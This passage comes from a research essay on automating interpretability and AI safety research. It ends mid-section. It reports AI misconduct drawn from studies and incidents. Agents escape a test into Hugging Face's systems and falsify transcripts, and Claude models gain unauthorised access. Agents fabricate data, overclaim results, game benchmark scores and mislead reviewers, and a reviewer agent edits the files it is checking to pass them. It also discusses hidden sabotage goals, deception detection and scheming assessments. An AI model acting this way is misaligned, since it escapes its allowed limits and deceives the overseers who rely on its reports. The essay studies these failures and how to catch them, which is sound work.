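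This audit relied on behaviour, and the saboteurs did not try to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues say the obvious next step is to test models that conceal their aims or notice when they are being tested.

### Why planted goals may be easier to find

A planted goal comes from brief training on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations. A goal that emerged gradually over ordinary training might be spread much more widely, so tools designed to find a compact trace could miss it.

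The way a behaviour is planted can also make it easier to find. The best tool in AuditBench has the model continue plain text. It succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing it, probably because continuing a document resembles their training. On models that had learned their behaviour from conversations and were trained more strongly against confessing it, no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these a future model with a naturally acquired goal would resemble.

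It may even be unclear whether a model has the goal that researchers tried to plant in it. Smith and colleagues point out that standard fine-tuning shapes a model's behavior rather than its beliefs, so it may produce a reflex rather than a goal. Training on documents sometimes gives a model the intended belief, but it can fail, particularly when the belief is implausible. If researchers also train the model never to reveal the belief, they can no longer confirm it by asking the model.

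Auditing games are still useful for ruling methods out. A tool that can't find a crudely planted objective is unlikely to find a subtle one that arose naturally. Success is weaker evidence than failure, but it means more if the tool works on models trained in several different ways.

### Labelling deception

A deception detector would make some of this investigation unnecessary by flagging when a model was trying to mislead someone. The usual design is a probe on the model's activations. Testing a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of these examples for strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

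Part of the difficulty is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without intending to, while a poker player bluffs to influence what the other players think. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides who gets the loan. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. It may have been planning to get information past the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about those applicants. The summaries are the same either way, so nobody can use them to decide how to label the example.

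Role-play creates another ambiguity, because a model that says something false may be writing fiction rather than trying to deceive the user. In a common test of honesty, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied as expected, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unwavering gaze, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI researcher.

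Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise. Anyone who assumed that it still believed it was Gemini would think it was lying when it claimed to be Qwen.

Researchers could instead look for statements the model believes to be false, which are much easier to produce than strategic deception. But they would still need to know what the model believes, and whether a character's lines in a role-play count.

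Researchers could also take the labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues accept that a plainly stated intention to deceive is usually enough to establish that a current model is being deceptive. But this method would label every unstated deception "honest", so a detector that had only learned to recognise written statements of intent would get a perfect score.

Studying agents on real tasks is more promising in one respect, because an agent's actions can contradict what it tells its users. But in real tasks, such a contradiction has more possible innocent explanations, which researchers have to rule out.

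Finally, a detector trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they argue that nobody could currently show that it worked, and that a company would need good evidence before delaying a release because of an alarm with no visible misbehaviour.

The most practical response is to choose a target that people can label. For example, an agent's code usually shows whether it tampered with the tests it was supposed to pass. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. Smith and colleagues consider such targets useful and harder to fake, but success on them wouldn't show that a probe can detect a strategic deceiver.

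### Investigating real incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts how the evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the case, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and METR's 91-page report does not mention interpretability.

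Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a fourth in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic blamed poor security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The last two are claims about why the models acted, and Anthropic planned an independent review by METR.

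Lindsey wrote in December that Anthropic's interpretability team now invests heavily in such investigations because they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team also works on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words. That monitoring is becoming more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

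One tool for this is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

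The training does not require the descriptions to be true. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions. Yogesh objects in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that such a tool can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore put more trust in themes that recur over neighbouring tokens, and check their conclusions by other means.

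Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was Russian, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with untranslated replies. This finding is much easier to trust than a claim about motives, because the faulty data exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

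A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is harder to confirm, because nobody can observe it directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked whether their measurements changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for test conversations than for real ones, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic.

### Prediction as a test

An explanation in terms of goals becomes checkable when it predicts something that rival explanations don't. Researchers can write down what each explanation predicts in new situations, then run the model and compare. If the situations are independent, the evidence for explanation $A$ over explanation $B$ is

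$$\prod_i \frac{P(\text{behaviour}_i\mid A)}{P(\text{behaviour}_i\mid B)}.$$

Giving the model that summarises loan applications more of the usual applications won't show whether its critical language is a reflex or part of a plan. Critical language is likely under either explanation, so every likelihood ratio is about 1. Researchers could instead tell the model that no monitor will read its summaries. If it has a plan, it no longer needs critical language as a code for nationality and could mention nationality directly, while a reflex should persist. Suppose, for illustration, that the critical language has a 90% chance of persisting if it is a reflex and a 20% chance if it is part of a plan. If it persists in three such situations, the evidence favours a reflex by $(0.9/0.2)^3$, or about 91 to 1.

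This assumes that the model believes what the researchers tell it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a planning model disbelieves them in all three situations, in which case it keeps up the critical language 95% of the time. The probability of the result is then $0.5\times0.2^3+0.5\times0.95^3\approx0.43$ if the model is planning, compared with 0.73 if the language is a reflex. The evidence for a reflex falls from 91:1 to about 1.7:1. Making the situations more realistic therefore matters more than adding more of the same kind. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes work that measured misbehaviour more accurately by replaying real conversations and simulating deployments.

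Researchers can also judge an explanation by using it to predict the effect of an intervention. Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme with "rabbit", and the descriptions suggested that it had already planned the word when it reached the end of the previous line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the change into a steering direction and applied it at that point. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another experiment, which an earlier issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises, steering Claude towards "desperate" raised its blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, while steering it towards "calm" lowered the rate to zero.

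A program can count how often such predictions come true, but the same counts can fit more than one explanation. The blackmail result might mean that something like desperation drives the behaviour, or that the direction is a crude summary of a richer representation of the situation. Measuring the same direction in cases where a model calmly conceals something could distinguish the two. Someone has to think of that comparison, decide whether the model took the situation to be real, and consider explanations that no one has proposed yet.

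## Does automating interpretability require general models?

Proposing an explanation that nobody has considered seems to require a general model. Whether interpretability needs such models matters for safety because a general model can do far more than its task requires, unlike a circuit-search program, which can do almost nothing else.

The claim that automating interpretability requires general models is strongest for a whole project. A language model learns from text about the world, so a description of what it has learned has to refer to the world. Judging the tax-filing feature, for example, required knowing what a tax form is for. Experiments also require code, and the agents that studied InterpBench circuits often failed because of ordinary programming mistakes. To interpret the results, a researcher has to know how networks behave, for instance that ablating heads one at a time can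 miss their backups. The literature helps too. The idea that most impressed Chanin in his SAE experiment came from a 2010 paper Claude found.

A narrow system can do many of these steps once someone has specified them exactly. But specifying them is much of the work, so automating only the rest could leave people as the bottleneck.

### Do better general models do better interpretability?

SAEScientist-Bench provides a direct comparison. Tan and colleagues compared agents' scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability, and found a rank correlation of 0.80. It rests on four models:

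| Model | General index | SAEScientist-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 51 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47 | 59.6 |

Only the last two are out of order. If $d$ is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings and $n$ is the number of models, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times2}{4\times15}=0.80.$$

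Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those orders give a correlation of at least 0.80, so a random order would do this well one time in six. The correlation was 1.0 for selectivity but only 0.4 for both activation rank and steering. A random order would reach at least 0.4 more than a third of the time.

The comparison covered only models with index scores measured at a similar, high level of reasoning effort. That left out Kimi K3, which came first on the benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 5, which came third. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the coding tool Codex and the other three models compared ran in Cursor, so the software may have affected Sol's position.

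General capability also didn't help equally with every kind of concept. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest index score of the four models, but it tied with Claude Opus 5 at 71.5 on the four tasks about specialised reports. Kimi K3 scored only 53.1 on those tasks, although it led on professional topics with 82.7.

A bigger problem is that every agent in the comparison was a general model. Even a perfect correlation would show only that stronger general models do better than weaker ones, not how a system trained specifically to find features would compare.

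The InterpBench experiment gives somewhat better evidence that capability matters. HyVE described most tasks correctly when it ran on Claude, Gemini or GPT models, but only a quarter when it ran on Qwen-3-Coder, a model specialised for programming. Skill at programming evidently wasn't enough, but Qwen-3-Coder had no special training in explaining circuits, so this experiment doesn't rule out specialised models either.

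### Programs that contain no language model

The case against needing general models starts with methods that already work without a language model to guide them, including ACDC, EAP-IG, Edge-SP, neural network verifiers and ARC's estimators. Khadka's MechRL policy learned a search procedure that carried over to new behaviours without access to the words in the prompts.

A person chose the behaviour, the prompts and the metric each time, as someone who thinks general models are necessary could point out. A project therefore needs broad knowledge somewhere, but not at every step. Wang and colleagues needed to know English to write their IOI templates, but a program could then generate the sentences and score the model on each.

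A better test can also make up for a weaker model. The agents in SAEScientist-Bench could not try steering with a feature before submitting it. Tan and colleagues calculated what the agents' average steering scores would have been if someone had picked the best-steering of each agent's three submissions for each task. Grok 4.6's average would have risen from 31.5 to 46.0. The average for GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest agent, would have risen from 20.5 to 29.4, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 5's average of 29.7 without this selection.

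These gains are overestimates, because the features would be chosen and graded by the same score. But a program could probably get some of the gain by steering with each candidate on separate prompts. For Portuguese, it would only have to recognise the language of the answers. For clinical symptoms or job postings, it would probably need a language model as a judge, so the process would still rely on some broad knowledge, but only in a small, fixed role.

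### Language models trained for one job

A specialised explainer is a language model with extra training for one explanatory task, such as describing a neuron. It is a compromise between a search program and a frontier agent. *Research*, the non-profit Transluce's catalogue of its work, describes plans for "Oversight Foundation Models" meant to be superhuman at measuring, testing and answering questions about other models' behaviour.

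The catalogue begins in October 2024 with work on explaining neurons automatically. In November 2025, Transluce published work on training language models to explain their own computations. In August 2026, it published a report on scaling activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, to trillion-parameter models. A November 2026 report is about predicting the effects of fine-tuning, which would help someone who wants to know what a dataset will do to a model before training on it.

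AuditBench showed that a specialised explainer can provide evidence that is hard to get through conversation. With an activation oracle, the agent usually exposed one model's hostility to AI regulation, which it rarely did through conversation alone. The oracle didn't improve results for every target model, however.

These explainers are used for a narrow task, but they are fine-tuned from general language models. To describe a tax-filing feature, an explainer needs knowledge of taxes, which it gets from the original model. Fine-tuning it to write short descriptions doesn't by itself remove the other things that model learned. Someone with the weights could probably fine-tune it again for another purpose.

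Such an explainer is safer mostly because of how people run it. If it receives one activation, returns one sentence and has no tools, it has few ways to cause harm directly. It can still mislead people, as the natural language autoencoder did when it named a king whom the text never mentioned. That autoencoder was built from a copy of its target, and an explainer built this way might also inherit any hidden aim the target has. Starting from a different model would reduce this risk, but explainers usually work less well that way.

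MechRL's policy is narrow in a stronger sense, because it can only cut edges or stop and has never learned to do anything else. If it games its reward, the result is a bad circuit. How much to trust an explainer should therefore depend on what it learned before its specialised training as well as on its current job. A restricted interface limits what an explainer built from a general model can do, but whoever stores its weights must still protect them as they would a general model's.

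### Knowledge, autonomy and capability

"General" can mean that a system knows about many subjects, that it can run a project by itself, or that it matches the model it studies in overall ability. Existing systems combine these properties in different ways:

| System | Broad knowledge | What it does before returning a result | Capability compared with its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | None | A fixed calculation | Far lower |
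| MechRL's policy | None | Many cuts, each with a computed reward | Far lower |
| Natural language autoencoder | Yes | Writes one description | Similar |
| Agents in SAEScientist-Bench | Yes | Chooses its own texts and measurements | Higher |

Naming features and choosing which behaviours to study clearly require broad knowledge, while ranking edges, computing a score and checking a proof do not. The answer is less obvious for tasks with a narrow goal and many possible approaches. For example, improving an SAE's F1 score requires no knowledge outside machine learning, but having read widely within the field helps, as the 2010 paper showed.

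The best evidence for autonomy comes from outside interpretability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, such as deception and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and tried to improve the model's scores on public safety benchmarks without making it much less capable.

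Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The agents' best methods outperformed the researchers' and also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had trained. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because a benchmark score, not a person's judgement, decides whether a fix works. Their result suggests that an autonomous agent can do well without guidance when it has such a score. It doesn't show that the agent could explain a circuit without guidance, because nobody has an equally good score for that task.

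Evidence from interpretability itself is less favourable to autonomy. When Haklay and colleagues gave Claude a fixed set of results, its one-pass explanations scored about as well as those of an agent that ran its own experiments. In SAEScientist-Bench, too, more investigation didn't reliably lead to a better choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash made about 21 requests for measurements per investigation and Kimi K3 only about 5, but Kimi scored 6 points higher. Making fewer requests didn't reliably help either, since GLM-5.2 also made about 5 and came second to last.

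Tan and colleagues found a similar contrast within one family of models. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly wrote texts to test the experts' reference feature before accepting or rejecting it. The same feature often appeared in Claude Sonnet 5's first search results, but Sonnet relied on the initial ranking and never tested the feature directly. The two models chose the reference feature about equally often, and their overall scores differed by 0.4 points. Opus's experiments may have better supported its conclusions, but the benchmark's scoring does not reflect that.

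Some autonomy is useful, though, because an agent needs to run new experiments to reject a wrong idea, as Opus 5 did with the supposed cat feature. A researcher could allow this without giving the agent control of the whole project, for example by letting it choose new texts but not the model, the metric or the final test.

### Can a weaker model explain a stronger one?

A program can study a network more capable than itself. EAP-IG, for example, can find circuits in language models even though it can't generate text. It is harder to say whether an explainer that writes its explanations in words can describe a model that has learned more than the explainer has.

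*A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (tsogt) argues that automating interpretability does require general models. The argument relies on the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If this is right, a smaller model may already have most of the concepts it needs to understand a larger one.

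Most experiments with explanatory agents don't test whether a weaker model can explain a stronger one, because the agent is the stronger model. Haklay and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.1 to explain circuits in models as small as GPT-2 small, and the 2026 agents in SAEScientist-Bench studied Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model. Chen and colleagues' methods carried over to larger models, but a training method can work on a larger model even if no one can explain what changed inside it.

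A weaker explainer would have most trouble with concepts it hasn't learned. Suppose a feature is active only on proofs that use a theorem the explainer has never encountered. The explainer might label it "advanced algebra". That label would predict activations well on random text, because very little of it contains advanced algebra. Algebraic proofs that don't use the theorem could expose the mistake, but the explainer would have no basis for choosing them as a test.

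An equally capable explainer is less likely to have this gap, which is one reason to start from a copy of the target, but using a copy brings back the problem of shared flaws. A weaker explainer from a different family might therefore be useful as a second check, even if its descriptions are cruder. When the two explainers disagree about whether a text should activate a feature, a program can measure the activation to see which was right.

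### If networks are easier to read than people thought

How capable an explainer must be also depends on how tangled networks are. Cammarata argues in an October 2026 essay that they are much less tangled than most researchers believed. He wants researchers to return to studying neurons and circuits directly, with agents running experiments on a large scale, instead of first training an SAE to break the network into features.

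Cammarata's argument begins with a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in an image model in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

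He explains most of the remaining confusing neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually adds related cases to what it originally detected. One neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected unrelated things.

Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

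Those figures come from different models and methods, so the change doesn't measure how much clearer networks have become. Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one job. He also describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have unrelated jobs because a tool had looked only at the preceding text. The neuron was often responding because the next word would be "boat".

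This example supports both sides of the argument about whether automating interpretability requires general models. An ordinary program could have avoided the mistake by including the following word. But someone first had to suspect that the tool was wrong, and a labeller that saw only the earlier text could have kept describing that neuron badly.

The companion paper from Tigges and colleagues, published in November, tests whether agents can describe neurons well enough to predict their activity. Their agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each. Given only a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. Text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

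In a harder test, the judge used the description to simulate the neuron's activation at each token. Where activations were strong, replacing the ablated neuron with this simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if ablating a neuron did 10 units of damage and 8 were repairable, the simulation would repair about 5.8. This is better evidence than the 95%, because random text rarely contains near misses and the simulation has to supply values that the rest of the model can use.

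Other researchers were more cautious about the essay. *MIT Technology Review* interviewed Cammarata and reported several of their replies, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises them. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay offered little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

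Potts's objection is weaker now that the companion paper has reported measurements, though only for one model. Nanda's view fits the direction of his interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had already shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress. Making neurons easier to interpret doesn't by itself solve those problems.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. A researcher can know what a neuron responds to without knowing how it works with thousands of others to produce an answer. Hilton's colleagues at ARC worked out what several neurons did in their 432-parameter network, but still couldn't estimate the network's accuracy well.

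The number of neurons involved also grows with model size. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's specialised subnetworks raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) followed this up in 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token to hold the increase in error to 2.9%.

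In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needed about 20 times as many per token. Someone explaining a single prediction would therefore have more neurons to account for in the largest model, even if every neuron had a clear description.

Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that these models' architectures are unpublished, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

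Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far, and he leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter little, much of interpretability could become a very large number of short labelling jobs, which a specialised explainer with no autonomy could do. If they matter a lot, the explainer would also have to work out which neurons act together and design experiments to prove it. HyVE's agents struggled with this even in very small circuits.

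## Handing a task to an agent and checking the result

An agent that designs its own experiments hands back code, data and a written report. The report is the easiest part to read but a poor place to look for mistakes. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems that do machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. Both sometimes used only a sample of the data they were given, or made up synthetic data, without disclosing this in the paper. Both also favoured experiments with high test scores when choosing what to report. A language model that audited the papers alone told flawed work from sound work 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. It was right 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

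Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes similar problems from several months of using agents for interpretability research. The agents had some successes, such as when one was asked to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, and identified a feature that Goodfire's researchers had already reported. But research has no equivalent of the tests programmers use to check whether software works, so agents struggled to judge when an experiment was finished or a result was too good to be true. They were usually too optimistic. An agent that couldn't download a dataset might draw the trend it expected to see. Others presented an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", or accepted a perfect score that came from a bug.

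According to Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software*, its product Silico includes an agent that plans and runs experiments. This commercial interest is a reason to trust Goodfire's account of the failures more than its account of the successes. Goodfire's main practical advice is to let agents work in notebooks, which keep code, results and comments in one file. This makes experiments quicker to check, and Goodfire found that human checking had become the bottleneck.

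### A procedure in seven steps

Suppose a researcher wants an agent to find the heads responsible for IOI in GPT-2 medium. Wang and colleagues took only a preliminary look at this larger model.

1. State the claim the work should support, and what would count against it. The claim might be that 40 heads or fewer keep at least 80% of the full model's logit difference on sentences about two people. This stops the agent from changing the question to suit its results. In Anthropic's study of automated researchers, Chen and colleagues had each agent describe its method in a short paper before training a model, then froze the paper so that the agent couldn't invent a rationale afterwards.
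2. Fix the metric and a hidden held-out test. This guards against gamed scores and findings that fit only the agent's own examples. The researcher chooses the ablation and the level of scoring, because faithfulness can rank the worse of two circuits higher, and sets aside sentences with a different structure. The test should be as close as possible to the intended use. In an earlier Anthropic study, nine copies of Claude outperformed people on a training problem, but The Decoder reported that the gains vanished in production.
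3. Limit the agent's access. This guards against tampering with the test and against harm unrelated to the task. Here the agent needs a copy of GPT-2 medium and a way to run experiments on it, but no internet connection. The limits have to cover every tool. Goodfire saw agents try to install software from the command line, run into a block, and then realise that they could install it through the notebook. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to keep held-out data out of reach, instead of relying on instructions.
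4. Run the whole task several times with different random seeds. One good result may be luck, and picking the best of many runs is hill-climbing on noise. The researcher should therefore set the number of runs in advance and look at all of them. Goodfire counts agreement between agents as a form of replication, but it is a weak form if they all run on the same model, because they may share a mistake or remember the same published circuit.
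5. Rerun the code from the beginning on a clean machine. This exposes invented results, missing files and choices that the agent didn't write down. Whoever reruns it, whether a person or another agent, shouldn't know what results to expect.
6. Try to break the finding. A reproducible result can still have the wrong explanation, or come from a bug that recurs on every run. The researcher can compare the circuit with lightly edited versions, try other ablations, and look for sentences on which a rival explanation predicts a different answer. A critic built on another model can help too. In one of Goodfire's examples, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.
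7. Read the write-up and compare each claim with the results. This catches exaggeration, which is easier to notice for someone who already knows the numbers.

A system that explains models could misreport what it finds, by accident or on purpose. The checks most likely to catch this are ones the system can't influence: rerunning its experiments, testing its predictions on new inputs, giving it some cases with known answers, and comparing its explanations with those of an unrelated model.

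### A reviewer that runs the code

Human reviewers often don't have time to rerun anything. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent to do it for interpretability research. This is the reviewing agent that Chenhao Tan's group was working on in 2025. It runs on Claude Code and receives a project's plan, code, data and report, along with a guide to the code. Separate agents then answer yes-or-no questions in three areas:

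| Area | Main questions |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Did the researcher, human or AI, follow the plan, and do the results support the conclusions? |
| Reproducibility | Does the code run, and does a fresh agent that can't see the report get results within 5% of the original ones? |
| Generalisation | Does the finding hold for at least one new input and one new model, and does any new method work on a similar task? |

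Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. In ten, an agent repeated published work, and in another ten, an agent studied an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. People wrote the other ten. MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times, and a single failing review was enough to record a failure. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The human projects had problems too, including missing code and a notebook that wouldn't open. But six of the ten reported uncertainty or statistical significance properly, which none of the agents' projects did.

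The worst mismatch between evidence and conclusion was in an agent's attempt to repeat the IOI work. In isolation, the agent's circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, so on average it gave the wrong name a slightly higher logit. But the agent concluded in its report that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was relying on its memory of published work. Finding this contradiction didn't require rerunning the code, but other problems were harder to find. In a project on acronyms, the original agent reported a correlation of 0.66, while the rerun gave 0.72. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it, and the human reviewer had found nothing wrong with the result.

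Three of the paper's authors reviewed the same projects as MechEvalAgent, using the same questions, with one person per project. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures they found, plus 51 they missed. Some of those 51 depend on how one reads the question, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to review an agent's project and about an hour to review a human's, while the human reviewers averaged 2.2 hours.

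MechEvalAgent also agreed with the human reviewers on more than 80% of answers, but a reviewer that passed everything would have agreed with them about as often. With about 20 questions per project, the 87 failures were roughly one answer in seven. Versions of MechEvalAgent that couldn't run code agreed only about 45% of the time, partly because they marked too many answers as failures.

The reviewing agent also needs supervision. Early versions sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass, against their instructions. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted the agent's access to files and monitored changes. The agent also tended to resolve ambiguous questions in a project's favor. People caught 20 failures that it missed. In one, a report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 for a whole task, but the figure came from translation alone.

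In his 2025 talk, Tan acknowledged that his group didn't know how to evaluate such an evaluator. Comparing the evaluator with people is a start, but this can't reveal errors that both miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a better test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with the help of agents.

### Errors that people can't see

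Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated research is most dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors pass. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, because people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't define one. The dangerous tasks are those on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. One candidate is deciding how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a more capable one.

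Under one plan, each generation of AI helps to establish that the next one is safe. Researchers need to estimate the probability that a new model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They can't safely test this by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as behavioural tests and probes, and judge what it implies.

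Agents could make these judgements worse without intending to deceive. Training on human approval teaches them to produce work that looks right to people, so their remaining errors tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test.

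Combining results is another problem, even if every result is correct as far as it goes. Suppose ten studies each find no sign of scheming. Each would do so 80% of the time if the model were safe and 40% of the time if it were scheming. If the studies are independent, together they favour safety by $2^{10}$, or about 1,000 to 1. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would have been reassuring either way. The ratio becomes

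$$\frac{0.9\times0.8^{10}+0.1}{0.9\times0.4^{10}+0.1}\approx2,$$

so ten studies are worth about as much as one. Agents that share weights and training data make such hidden connections more likely, and they can produce far more studies than people can compare.

Most sciences can correct their errors over time. Physicists widely believed that light travelled through an ether until later experiments and theory changed their minds. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, a company could release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

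That last point limits how much of interpretability the argument covers. An agent's mislabeling of a head in GPT-2 does little harm and can be corrected later. The argument is much stronger for a claim about a model's goals that helps a company decide whether to release the model. Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons to expect agents' errors to be harder to find than people's, but no measurements. MechEvalAgent shows that agents can catch errors that people overlook, but most of its additional findings came from running code and trying new cases, where human judgement was not the main difficulty.

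### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen and colleagues cite this argument as one reason for choosing problems that benchmarks can measure. For each of the ten problems, their agents optimised three to five benchmarks. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score after training}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}.$$

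The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieved 90%, 90% and 0% on three benchmarks, the average would be 60%, but the geometric mean would be 0. An agent therefore couldn't get a high overall score by neglecting one benchmark to do well on the others.

According to Anthropic, the best methods achieved between 26% and 96% of the possible improvement. They beat the best human proposal on all seven problems for which the 28 researchers had submitted ideas. But the researchers got no scores and no chance to revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates its score. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as evidence for a division of labour, in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them, rather than as a direct comparison.

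Monitoring also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

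*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a version of the study on Anthropic's website, reports that the winning methods made models worse at following instructions on all ten problems. On five of them, the instruction-following score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the capability check because its samples were too small to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

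The interpretability task closest to the study's is improving an SAE on artificial data, where a program can also compute the score. The study is much weaker evidence about explaining models, because the agents only had to change a model's behavior, not work out why it had behaved badly. On jailbreaks, the agents combined further training with editing a direction in the activations that controls refusals. Human researchers had already identified this direction in 2024, so the agents didn't have to discover it themselves.

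### Rewarding methods that help with other tasks

Interpretability could have a comparable score if researchers rewarded methods for speeding up other work. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025) proposes the following loop:

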